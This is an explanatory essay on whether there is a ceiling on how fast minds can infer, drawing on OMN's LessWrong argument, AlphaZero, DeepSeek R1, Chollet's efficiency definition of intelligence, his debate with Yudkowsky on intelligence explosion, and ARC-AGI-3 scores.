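# Is There an Upper Limit on How Fast Any Mind Can Infer and Deduce?

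## What a limit on inference would limit

A limit on inference would be a ceiling on how fast any thinking system, brain or machine, can draw conclusions. Computer scientists, neuroscientists, physicists and artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters have all written about such a ceiling, often with different quantities in mind. This is partly because "fast" can mean different things, and partly because drawing a conclusion covers two rather different activities.

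Inference means reaching conclusions from observations and prior knowledge, usually with some uncertainty left. A doctor who sees a rash and a fever and thinks of measles is inferring, and a blood test could change her mind. Deduction means deriving what already follows from given premises, with no new observations. In a sudoku, the printed digits determine every empty square, but the solver may still need twenty minutes to fill them in. The solver needs only time and patience to finish, while the doctor reaches a point where thinking harder can't replace the blood test.

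Evidence is usually measured in bits. One bit doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another, so two bits quadruple the odds and ten multiply them by 1,024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, illustrates this in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, on the site Read the Sequences, with a lottery that has 131,115,985 possible tickets and one winner. In his example, a box always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps a quarter of the time for a losing one. A beep is therefore four times as likely for the winner as for a loser, so it is worth two bits. If fourteen independent boxes all beep for a ticket, they provide 28 bits, and the odds are about two to one that the ticket wins. Being 99% sure takes 34 bits. Ten boxes are not enough for any mind to reliably identify the winner, because on average more than a hundred losing tickets would also set off all ten.

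The lottery calculation is easy because the example specifies how often the box beeps. For real hypotheses, the exact calculation is usually intractable, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on *amount of evidence*. So a mind can have enough evidence to settle a question and still be unable to work out the answer.

### Four meanings of "rate"

A rate of inference is the number of conclusions reached per unit of some resource, which may be time, operations (elementary steps of computing), energy or observations. Each of these rates could have its own limit.

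Neuroscientists have measured something close to the rate per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of human performance from most of a century and puts the typical figure at about 10 bits per second, though reading and recognising objects reach 45 or 50. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can eliminate each second. An advanced typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. A record-holding speedcuber who studies a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded takes in 65 bits, or about 12 per second. The senses, meanwhile, gather roughly a billion bits per second.

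*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They think the limit of 10 bits per second holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. Even if the figure is right, it describes only humans and doesn't show that a differently built mind would have the same limit.

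How much a mind can infer per operation depends on its method. A pupil who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time needs 99 additions, while a pupil who multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result needs only two operations. Computer scientists use the term algorithmic efficiency for how little computation a method needs to reach a given result, which a faster computer does not change. Forecasters often use a measure called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A laboratory that doubles its computation and finds a training method needing a fifth of the operations increases its effective compute tenfold.

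Energy matters because somebody has to supply it, as food or electricity. It also trades off against speed, because a chip can often do more operations per joule when it runs more slowly.

The remaining possibility is a limit on how much a mind can infer per observation. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposed a related definition of intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a page on the benchmarks that grew out of the paper, summarizes it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills on unknown tasks. A child who picks up a card game after three hands does better per observation than a program that needs ten million, even if the program plays them all within an hour. Deduction has no such rate because it uses no observations.

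Improving one rate can leave the others unchanged. A dog that thinks faster, for example, reaches more conclusions per second, but they are the same conclusions. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) borrows the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea that such a dog is still unlikely to play chess.

### Picking one candidate out of 1,024

Suppose a questioner has to find the right one of 1,024 equally likely candidates by asking yes-or-no questions. Ten answers can form 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 different strings of yes and no, one for each candidate. Nine answers can form only 512 strings, so some candidates would share a string, and no questioner could tell those apart. A guess such as "is it number 17?" could find the right candidate immediately, but only one time in 1,024, and no strategy averages fewer than ten questions.

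Many strategies average more than ten questions. *Information, Entropy, Life, and the Universe* points out that a yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only when both replies are equally likely. Asking whether the number is 17 gains only about 0.011 of a bit, and a questioner who goes through the candidates one at a time needs about 512 questions on average. A better strategy can cut that to 10, but even a mind a million times cleverer still needs ten answers.

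Finding the good questions is easy if the questioner may ask anything, because she can number the candidates in binary and ask for each digit in turn. Real investigators rarely have that freedom. A doctor has a fixed list of tests, each positive for some diseases and negative for others, and she wants the sequence that identifies the disease with the fewest tests on average. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that this problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the list grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem stays NP-hard even when every test picks out only three candidates, according to *Optimum Binary Search Trees on the Hierarchical Memory Model* (2008).

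An obvious shortcut is to always choose the test that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. This is often good enough, but it doesn't always find the best plan. Even for equally likely candidates, *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) cites a proof that guaranteeing a plan within any factor smaller than 4 of the best is NP-hard. If the tests also differ in cost and the candidates in probability, the known guarantees get looser. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) gives a method whose plan costs at most 8 ln *m* times as much as the best one for *m* candidates, or about 55 times as much for 1,024 candidates. These are worst cases, and an ordinary list of medical tests may be much easier, but choosing a test can still take far more computation than processing its result.

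A faster computer shortens the time spent choosing tests but not the tests themselves, so how much it helps depends on which part was slow to begin with. Suppose each laboratory test takes an hour, and choosing the next one takes an hour of computing. Ten rounds take 20 hours. A computer a thousand times faster cuts the total computing time to 36 seconds, but the job still takes just over 10 hours. If choosing each test had taken 99 hours, the same computer would have cut the job from 1,000 hours to about 11.

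When each test determines one binary digit, no test depends on an earlier answer, so ten laboratories could run all ten at once and finish in an hour instead of ten. This raises the rate per second but not the rate per observation, since ten answers are still needed. If each answer could take four values instead of two, however, it could carry two bits, and five answers would be enough.

### A ceiling that exists, one that is near, and one that matters

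Someone who says that inference has a limit may mean that a limit exists, that it lies near the level of human minds or present AI, or that it would slow AI progress enough to matter to a forecast. People often mistakenly move from one of these claims to another.

It is easy to show that a limit exists, at least for a given machine. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so on any agreed measure of performance, some program must be the best or tie for best. We can know this without identifying the program, but the argument doesn't show how well it would perform.

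A limit on how fast any mind can infer would not show that humans are close to it. A reader's comment under *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous computer scientist OMN, draws a comparison with multiplication. The commenter grants that there are theoretical limits to how fast a processor of a given power can multiply, but would not back the whole of human civilization against a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981, in a multiplication contest. Multiplication has a speed limit, and people are nowhere near it. Learning may differ from multiplication, but that would take a separate argument. Walsh, who is generally sceptical of runaway AI, sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to a limit, and equally little reason to think that any limit is far beyond it.

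A forecast also depends on how high the ceiling is, not only on whether one exists. Hypothetically, if effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would take twelve years to reach a ceiling a trillion times above today's level, so a three-year forecast could ignore the ceiling. If the ceiling were only a hundred times above today's level, growth would reach it in two years, and a forecast of continued tenfold growth would be ten times too high by the third year.

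Even a ceiling close to human level might not matter much if it applied to a rate that was not the bottleneck. Suppose the most any mind could learn from an observation was what the best human scientist learns from it. A machine that reached this limit and thought a thousand times faster than the scientist would still get through a year's worth of deduction in under nine hours, and its owners could run many copies. It would gain far less in work that has to wait for experiments, just as the fast computer above still needed ten hours of laboratory time.

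Progress can also stall even if there is no upper limit on minds in general. Walsh gives the example of a system that improves itself repeatedly, each time by half as much as the time before. If it starts at 1 and first gains a half, the total runs 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … and never passes 2. A forecaster who saw this pattern would be right to expect little more from that system, but wrong to conclude that no better mind is possible, since a different design might not follow the pattern.

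### The three main views

OMN holds that a system has to make inferences in sequence, building each on knowledge it already has. A superintelligence is possible on this view, but training one will always take a lot of data and time. The essay argues against Yudkowsky's remark that a superintelligence would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

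Chollet sees intelligence as an efficiency with an upper limit. He calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" in a post that Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. According to Towell, Chollet also thinks that humans are already close to the bound.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known proponents of the view that any ceiling lies far above us. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they agree that intelligence is not a single quantity but insist that there are levels AI hasn't reached. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that better software alone could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

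Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Chollet's bound concerns how much a mind learns from its experience, while Forethought's estimate is in units of computation, so humans could be near the best possible on the first measure and very far from it on the second. Yudkowsky's apple example does conflict with both OMN and Chollet, because it concerns how much a mind could infer from almost no data.

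A limit on inference matters to forecasters because it could limit a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". In simplified models of the loop, progress goes to infinity. Real progress would have to stop somewhere, and where it stops depends partly on the limit. In a research note, Forethought reasons that if present systems are already close to the limit, the loop can't improve them much further. A very high limit would allow extreme capabilities and extremely fast progress toward them. But Forethought also acknowledges that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit, so a forecaster who knew the exact limit would still have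 to estimate how quickly the gains shrink before systems reach it.

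## The view that thinking cannot skip steps

OMN, who has a doctorate in computer science and has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, published *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* on the forum LessWrong in May 2023. In it, OMN replies to two groups. One doubts that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, can ever be generally intelligent, because these networks need so much more data than a child does. The other, which includes Yudkowsky, with his example of the falling apple, expects a superintelligence to need almost no data. OMN thinks both groups are wrong to expect a good learner to need very little data.

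### The argument

Suppose a woman says that she has three siblings, the first a brother and the second a sister. No mind could tell from this whether the third is a brother or a sister. OMN defines the maximum inference of a body of data as everything the data supports, however much work it takes to derive.

A mind with limited time will infer much less than the maximum possible. Even in mathematics, where every theorem already follows from the axioms, OMN would bet that there is a hard limit on how fast any intelligence could reach certain results.

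Minds make progress by storing what they have worked out as abstractions, which are rules and concepts they can apply to new problems. A child first multiplies by repeated addition, then memorizes the single-digit multiplication table, and then uses it in a method for multiplying longer numbers. The order matters, since nobody learns to exponentiate before learning to multiply. Some abstractions are useful outside the domain where they were learned. GPT-2, a language model trained on text, can identify images reasonably well with little modification. OMN concludes that intelligence depends more on the abstractions a mind already has than on how quickly it forms new ones. In a forum comment under the full username OneManyNone, OMN guesses that thinking speed has a limit and that geniuses simply have better thoughts, much as a chess master sees the right move at a glance.

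A mind could also get a head start from inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make a learner favour some hypotheses before it sees data. For years, image-recognition networks examined pictures through a small sliding window, so that shifting a picture by a few pixels could not change the result. OMN counts such preferences as knowledge. If a random network happened to contain the same numbers as a fully trained one, it would have all the same knowledge, entirely as inductive bias. Nobody will ever get such a network by chance, and people have a poor record of designing good biases by hand. Another superintelligence could design them, but it would have had to get its own knowledge from somewhere.

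OMN doesn't number the premises, but the argument that training must be slow goes roughly like this:

1. A body of data supports only so much, however long a mind thinks about it.
2. A mind reaches conclusions in sequence, building each one on its data and on what it already knows.
3. So for any conclusion and any starting knowledge, there is a smallest possible number of steps.
4. A mind that needs fewer steps must have started with more knowledge, and inductive bias counts as knowledge.
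5. That knowledge came from somewhere, so an earlier learner, a designer or evolution had to take the steps instead.
6. For something like general intelligence or a theory of gravity, the smallest number of steps from very little knowledge is large.

### How large is the smallest number of steps?

Premise 3 is close to true by definition. Steps come in whole numbers, so every task has a minimum number of them, even a quick one like adding two digits. The conclusion therefore depends on premise 6, and the essay gives little support for it. OMN says that the minimum might be quite small, but calls it reasonable to assume that it is large. OMN also says in a footnote that discovering gravity might take only linear time once a mind has the minimum data, meaning that twice as much data would take twice as long. OMN suggests that the work for each piece of data would still be large, but gives no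 estimate.

A large number of steps can still be done quickly. A billion steps in sequence take about 32 years at one step per second, but only one second at a billion steps per second. To show that training must be slow, OMN would need to know both how many steps it takes and how long each one lasts. One commenter asked what "slow" was compared to, and whether a toddler would count as slow. OMN replied that the question has no rigorous answer, and would not be surprised whether or not humans turned out to be about as good as possible at learning from limited data.

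The argument also applies mainly to minds that start with little knowledge, so it doesn't rule out a superintelligence. OMN points out that engineers have to build an AI system only once and can then copy it or improve it directly. So even if premise 6 is true, it mainly limits the first system to learn something. We can infer much less from it about how quickly a system that has already read most of the internet could learn more.

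Other commenters accepted that a maximum inference exists (premise 1) but doubted that it matters. One argued that people throw away almost all the data they take in and lack the computing power to make full use of the rest, so a machine with the same data and more computation should learn much faster. It also wouldn't need to get anywhere near the maximum, because hundreds of terabytes of text and tens of thousands of years of video and audio are available online.

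A commenter raised a different objection to Premise 2. They argued that a mind with a large memory could keep millions of hypotheses at once and weigh each by its probability, so it could act on the expectation that objects fall before it had a coherent theory of gravity. OMN replied that the mind would still have to build all those hypotheses, which takes processing. The commenter had already granted that the work for each decision grows at least in proportion to the number of hypotheses. So they agree about the total work, but the commenter is right that a mind can often make good decisions before it reaches the final conclusion.

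### AlphaZero

The commenters' best example against premise 6 is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. One commenter recalled that it could teach itself almost any game like chess or Go in an afternoon, from the rules alone. In doing so it rediscovered, by the commenter's estimate, 400 years of chess theory and 2,000 years of Go theory, which seemed "neither slow nor ungeneral".

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program was trained. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Its parameters start out random, so the program plays randomly at first. Before each move, the program explores 800 possible continuations, using the network to pick out promising ones. After the game, training adjusts the network to better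 predict the moves the search favored and the actual result, which improves the next search.

AlphaZero trained for nine hours and 44 million games in chess, 12 hours and 24 million games in shogi (Japanese chess), and 34 hours and 21 million games in Go. It overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours, and the finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. It also discovered the twelve most popular human openings by itself.

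DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to play AlphaZero's 44 million training games in nine hours. A single chip would have taken about five years, and a person playing one game an hour, day and night, would take about 5,000 years. AlphaZero therefore learned a lot per second but very little per game, so both sides can cite it. When a commenter asked whether a superintelligence could play millions of games against itself, OMN replied that this would count as a lot of processing. Someone else later suggested a weaker version of the essay's claim, that a learner needs either a lot of good data or a lot of computation. AlphaZero supports this version, but not the idea that learning has to take a long time.

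The paper is also relevant to what OMN says about abstractions. During play, AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish searched 70 million, but AlphaZero's network had learned which positions were worth searching. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so what AlphaZero learned from chess didn't help it with shogi. This fits OMN's complaint that a system that had mastered one task by trial and error wouldn't necessarily learn another any faster. OMN also complained that designers had to tune such systems to each problem. AlphaZero is a counterexample, because it used the same network architecture and almost the same settings for all three games.

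Board games are also unusually easy to learn in this way. The rules determine which moves are best, so finding them is deduction, and AlphaZero could generate as many practice games as its computing time allowed. A researcher can't learn how a new drug affects the liver through self-play.

### The size of the genome

Premises 4 and 5 treat inductive bias as knowledge that somebody or something had to acquire. One commenter pointed out that humans seem to need very little of it. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs at two bits each, or roughly 775 megabytes, and Asimov Press's *How Much Information is in DNA?* estimates that the best general compression saves about another 25%. Language models train on terabytes of text. If engineers could find a gigabyte of starting information as good as the genome, they might be able to build a machine that learns from as few examples as a toddler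 does.

OMN hadn't realized that the number was so low, and replied that DNA is only part of what makes a human. A cell also needs machinery to decode it, including whatever matches the bases to amino acids, and a baby's development depends partly on the state of the mother's body. Nobody has built an organism from DNA alone. On this view, DNA is like the input to a very large function that produces a human. Another commenter then allowed for nine times as much information outside the DNA as inside it, and still got less than 10 gigabytes for a newborn. This mostly convinced OMN, who agreed that the description of a human could be very small.

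But something small can still be very hard to find. A random 30-digit password fits in 13 bytes, yet a thief who tries every possibility could need 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. Evolution took billions of years to arrive at the human genome, so the objection does not refute premise 5. The objection is stronger against the claim that AI will always need enormous amounts of data, because the genome suggests that a short and very useful inductive bias exists, and engineers may have better ways to look for one than evolution did. OMN accepted that the argument relies on engineers not finding it.

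### Reinforcement learning since 2023

The essay ends by asking why the AI field's heavy investment in reinforcement learning never produced the results it hoped for. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. OMN answers that systems that start from nothing and practise a narrow range of tasks never build the abstractions they need to generalize. Large language models do build them, because they first learn to predict text from a large part of the internet. OMN adds that reinforcement learning becomes much easier once a system has this base of knowledge. In 2023, however, the essay's examples of using it on language models were making them follow instructions and stopping them from saying racist things.

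The bet has since succeeded. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a language model already trained to predict text and trained it further with rewards for correct answers in the right format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model's answers got longer during training and that it started to reconsider what it had already written. DeepSeek then added some worked examples to the training, and the finished model scored 79.8%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

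*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers the dominant way to train reasoning models after their initial training on text. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) says the same about mathematics and logic, but notes that most of this work trains and tests models only where a program can check the answer.

So OMN was right that reinforcement learning works much better on top of a language model, but the essay's verdict on the bet is out of date. R1 is also a good example of skipping steps. DeepSeek used its large model to produce training examples for smaller models, which then did better than a small model trained with the same reinforcement learning directly. The smaller models could skip the trial and error because the large model had already done it, as we would expect from premises 4 and 5.

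A controlled experiment gives some idea of how much prior knowledge is necessary. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths and checked whether the models could solve a problem at least once in 128 attempts. Training on problems of up to 10 operations made the models' first attempts more reliable but didn't let them solve anything new. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could already sometimes solve, extended what they could solve, even to problems of 15 to 20 operations.

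In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often the models had seen a certain kind of story, such as one about a zoo or a school, before reinforcement learning began. When simple examples of that kind of story made up 0.1% or less of the earlier training data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. With 1%, they could learn to solve even the longest problems of that kind. The models were tiny and the problems artificial, but the results match OMN's claim that what a system can learn next depends on what it already knows. They also suggest that a small amount of prior knowledge can be enough.

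Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove something similar for a simplified class of language models. Their result depends on how many times more likely the ideal model is to give a good answer than the model that training starts from. If the ideal model would write a certain proof half the time and the starting model writes it once in two million attempts, this ratio is a million. Call the largest such ratio *C*. In the worst case, any training method in their framework must draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of *C* and e<sup>*R*/*β*</sup>, where *R* is the largest possible reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

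Premise 6 lacks this kind of number, which shows how much extra computation a lack of knowledge can require. But Foster and colleagues also show that starting with a poor model doesn't have to increase the amount of feedback needed. Given enough computation, a method that chooses its attempts well can learn from a manageable number of rewards even when *C* is enormous. According to OMN, learning from little knowledge should require a lot of both data and time, but in this setting only the time is unavoidable.

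## The view that intelligence is an efficiency with an optimum

Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency at acquiring new skills, judged only against what a learner knew at the start and what it had to be shown. Unlike Foster and colleagues, he leaves out computation. High skill alone doesn't show intelligence on this definition, because a developer with unlimited training data can produce as much skill as she likes. AlphaZero, which played 44 million practice games, would presumably count as very skilled at chess but not especially intelligent.

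### The 2019 formula

In simplified form, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

- *Value* is a weight for how much the task matters.
- *Skill* is how well the learner's finished method does in situations it didn't practise on.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that the learner can't get from its built-in knowledge or from the simplest method that worked in practice.
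- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the learner had built in at the start.
- *Experience* is the relevant information that practice offered the learner and that it hadn't yet absorbed.

Chollet expresses generalization difficulty, priors and experience as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. No method can compute that length in general, so anyone who uses the formula has to approximate the length.

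Suppose the shortest good strategy for a card game is 1,000 bits long, and two players, Ada and Ben, each already know 200 of those bits. Ada learns the other 800 the first time she sees them. Ben keeps missing things, so his practice hands contain 2,800 relevant bits, many of them repeats, by the time he has learned the game. As fractions of the strategy's length, Ada's priors and experience add up to 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and Ben's to 0.2 + 2.8 = 3. If both reach a skill of 1, and the game has a value of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5, Ada scores 0.5 and Ben about 0.17, so by this measure she is three times as intelligent as he is at this game.

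Ben's score would be the same if he played his hands a thousand times faster. Chollet says the formula could also include efficiency with time, energy or computation, but he leaves these out because he thinks efficiency with information is the most useful target for AI research.

### The rounder ball

In March 2026, Chollet wrote a series of posts about how far this efficiency can go, and the economics writer Noah Smith quotes them in *what will more intelligence actually*. Chollet compared intelligence to the roundness of a ball, which more polishing hardly improves once the ball is almost a perfect sphere. He complained that people instead think of it as something like the height of a tower, which can keep increasing, so that a future AI could have an IQ of 10,000.

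The card game shows why a ratio like this can have a maximum. Ada's priors and experience added up to exactly the 1,000 bits in the strategy, and nobody could arrive at that strategy with fewer, except by a lucky guess. Ben could become three times as efficient if he missed nothing, but Ada can't become more efficient because she already wastes no information.

Chollet gave no figure for how close people are to the maximum, but he wrote that smart humans "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet", which suggests a small gap. Towell supports Chollet's view with scores from ARC, Chollet's original set of grid puzzles. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, from which the solver must infer a rule and apply it to a new grid. Towell says that people score about 85% and AI systems much lower. AI systems have since caught up. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5*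 that the model of that name had scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC. Comparing people with machines doesn't measure how far either is from the best possible. In 2019, Chollet saw no a priori reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper bound.

Human intelligence may also be close to the optimum for some tasks and far from it for others. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, and their time grows only about in proportion to the number of points. But Chollet reports that when experiments asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. People also can't work with shapes in four dimensions. He attributes this to evolution, which prepared human minds for finding their way around but not for these other problems.

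### What can still grow

Even a learner at the maximum could become far more productive through copying. If Ada were a program, she and 999 copies could each learn a different game and then share their skills directly with one another. Each would then know 1,000 games after practising only one.

Smith points out that companies can get more machine workers by building data centers, whereas the number of people depends on the birth rate. He also thinks that machines could improve a factory through the amount of data they can handle, without being cleverer than its staff. For example, a rare-earth refinery could record everything its workers and equipment do, and an AI could use the recordings to suggest hundreds of small changes to try.

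Chollet accepts that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but says that people can mostly get these from external tools. Towell disagrees about working memory. A person can store 500 variables in a notebook but can still compare only about seven at a time, and so will miss any pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which takes into account how thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is a tool people built and use. But if AI counts as a human tool, the claim that people can match machines by using tools places no limit on machines.

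"Marginal" improvements can also matter when they compound. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments in a row, and misreading any one of them ruins it. A scientist who reads each experiment correctly 90% of the time completes about 12% of such projects. A machine that reads 99% correctly is only a tenth better on each experiment, but completes about 82% of the projects. The gap would be smaller if the scientist could notice her mistakes later and go back to correct them.

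### The 2017 essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Before he published his definition, Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that machines designing better machines would not lead to runaway growth. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

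Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. He wrote that human intelligence is specialized in being human, as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds with no patterns, and that our world has patterns.

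Yudkowsky's example was a series of coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with that bias but useless for most others. Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, gets close to 73% for that coin within a couple of hundred flips and can also learn the bias of any other coin. But it can't detect that heads and tails are alternating, which a person sees almost immediately. So some minds are more general than others in the kind of world we have. This is also a problem for the ball comparison, because Laplace's rule is close to the best possible for coins with an unknown fixed bias, yet a mind that recognizes more kinds of pattern easily outperforms it on other problems. By 2019, Chollet had moved closer to Yudkowsky's view of the theorem. He wrote that its even weighting of problems doesn't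 fit the tasks that matter in our universe, though he still considered human intelligence highly specialized.

Chollet next argued that ability depends on environment and culture. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal intelligence, and he expected that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in today's world, would achieve no more than a smart person does. Yudkowsky answered that human children have always had other people around, so natural selection didn't favor minds that could develop without them, and we can't infer that such a mind is impossible. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that far surpassed human Go players after three days of playing against itself. He agreed that every mind needs some experience, but this doesn't mean that every mind needs a lot. OMN's premise 6 has the same gap. Chollet's argument is stronger outside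 games, where self-play can't replace experiments.

Chollet also noted that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. Yudkowsky thought this showed very little, since all human brains have nearly the same design. He pointed out that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than anyone else's or 10,000 times faster, and that the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee don't show that humans can't go to the moon. The narrow range of intelligence among people is therefore weak evidence for a nearby ceiling, though it isn't evidence for a distant one either.

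They disagreed most directly about the pace of progress. Chollet argued that civilization has long been improving its own problem-solving, yet its progress has been linear. In his view, physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous fifty years, even though scientists now need longer training and work in narrower fields. Whenever one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. In the interview clip *François Chollet*, from AI Podcast, he calls self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, for the same reason.

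Yudkowsky replied that world GDP has grown exponentially. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but blamed bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to slow a single unified AI. *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, sides with Yudkowsky, arguing that science has been accelerating because scientists use their discoveries to make more, as when physicists run computer simulations.

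Part of this disagreement may be about units. Walsh points out that exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each major discovery takes ten times as much effort as the one before, and total effort grows tenfold every decade. Science then makes one major discovery per decade, which is linear progress if we count discoveries and exponential progress if we measure the difficulty of the problems it can solve.

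Yudkowsky also accepted that bottlenecks slow research. He guessed that computers a thousand times faster would speed up AI research by a factor of five at most, and that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed it up by a factor of only 50, which would still turn a decade of research into about ten weeks. So the two men mostly disagree about how much bottlenecks slow progress.

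Evidence from 2026 gives Chollet's view some support. Smith observes that AI has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for 87 years, while employment has barely changed and productivity growth is decent but not amazing. Bottlenecks would explain this, but so would a delay while companies work out how to use the new systems.

Yudkowsky's most general objection is to an inference he calls "bounded, therefore harmless". He argues that intelligence could have a maximum and still be dangerous, just as a supernova has a finite temperature but would kill someone in a fireproof suit.

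Walsh had already argued in 2016 that we don't know how high such a maximum would be. Besides physical limits such as the speed of light, he considers limits that emerge in complex systems. One example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships, based on the brain and group sizes of primates. Intelligence might have a limit of this kind. Walsh expects the physical limits on electronic machines to be much higher than those on brains, but a limit that emerges from complexity could be anywhere, and he gives no way to calculate it. To find it, someone would have to measure how efficiently people and machines learn.

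### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closest to such a measurement. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation hoped the benchmark would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI learn by acting. It consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55.

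The score depends on how many actions a player takes. This includes both the actions spent working out the game and those spent winning it, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula for each completed level as

level score = min(1.15, (*h* ÷ *a*)<sup>2</sup>)

where *a* is the AI's number of actions and *h* is the upper median among people who completed the level on their first try at the game. An unfinished level scores zero. If the human figure is 100 actions, an AI that takes 200 gets 25%, and one that takes 1,000 gets 1%. Experimenting is therefore expensive, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out.

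An AI that takes 93 actions reaches the maximum of 115% for the level, and one that takes 20 gets the same score. The extra 15% can make up for a slower level, but the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. The human figure comes from a fairly typical successful player, so an AI could get full marks without matching the best people. The score shows whether a system has caught up with ordinary human players, but not how much better than them a system could be.

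Scores rose quickly in 2026. The best system at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to an April revision of the foundation's paper. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on its Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, carries out its moves and manages its memory. The foundation uses the standard one to compare models from different companies. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. This fits Chollet's point that external tools can make up for limited memory, although here the tools helped a machine.

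An AI can score below 100% because it fails levels or because it uses more actions than the human figure. Levels are weighted 1, 2, 3 and so on, so in a game with five levels, an AI that matches the human figure on the first four and fails the last gets 10/15, or 67%. One that completes all five but uses about 22% more actions than the human figure on each also gets 67%. The squaring also exaggerates changes in efficiency. If the systems had finished every level, the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% would have required only about an elevenfold reduction in actions.

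ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out half of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because it counts what a system experiences during the game but not what it knew beforehand. These models learned from an enormous amount of text before they played their first level. In 2019, Chollet advised against using this kind of test on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have, because they could do well without learning efficiently.

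*VISTA* reports the total number of actions alongside the capped score, so a system that needed half as many actions as people would stand out. To find out how close people are to the optimum, however, researchers would need to compare the number of actions people take with the fewest in which any possible player, starting with the same knowledge, could reliably work out a game and win it.

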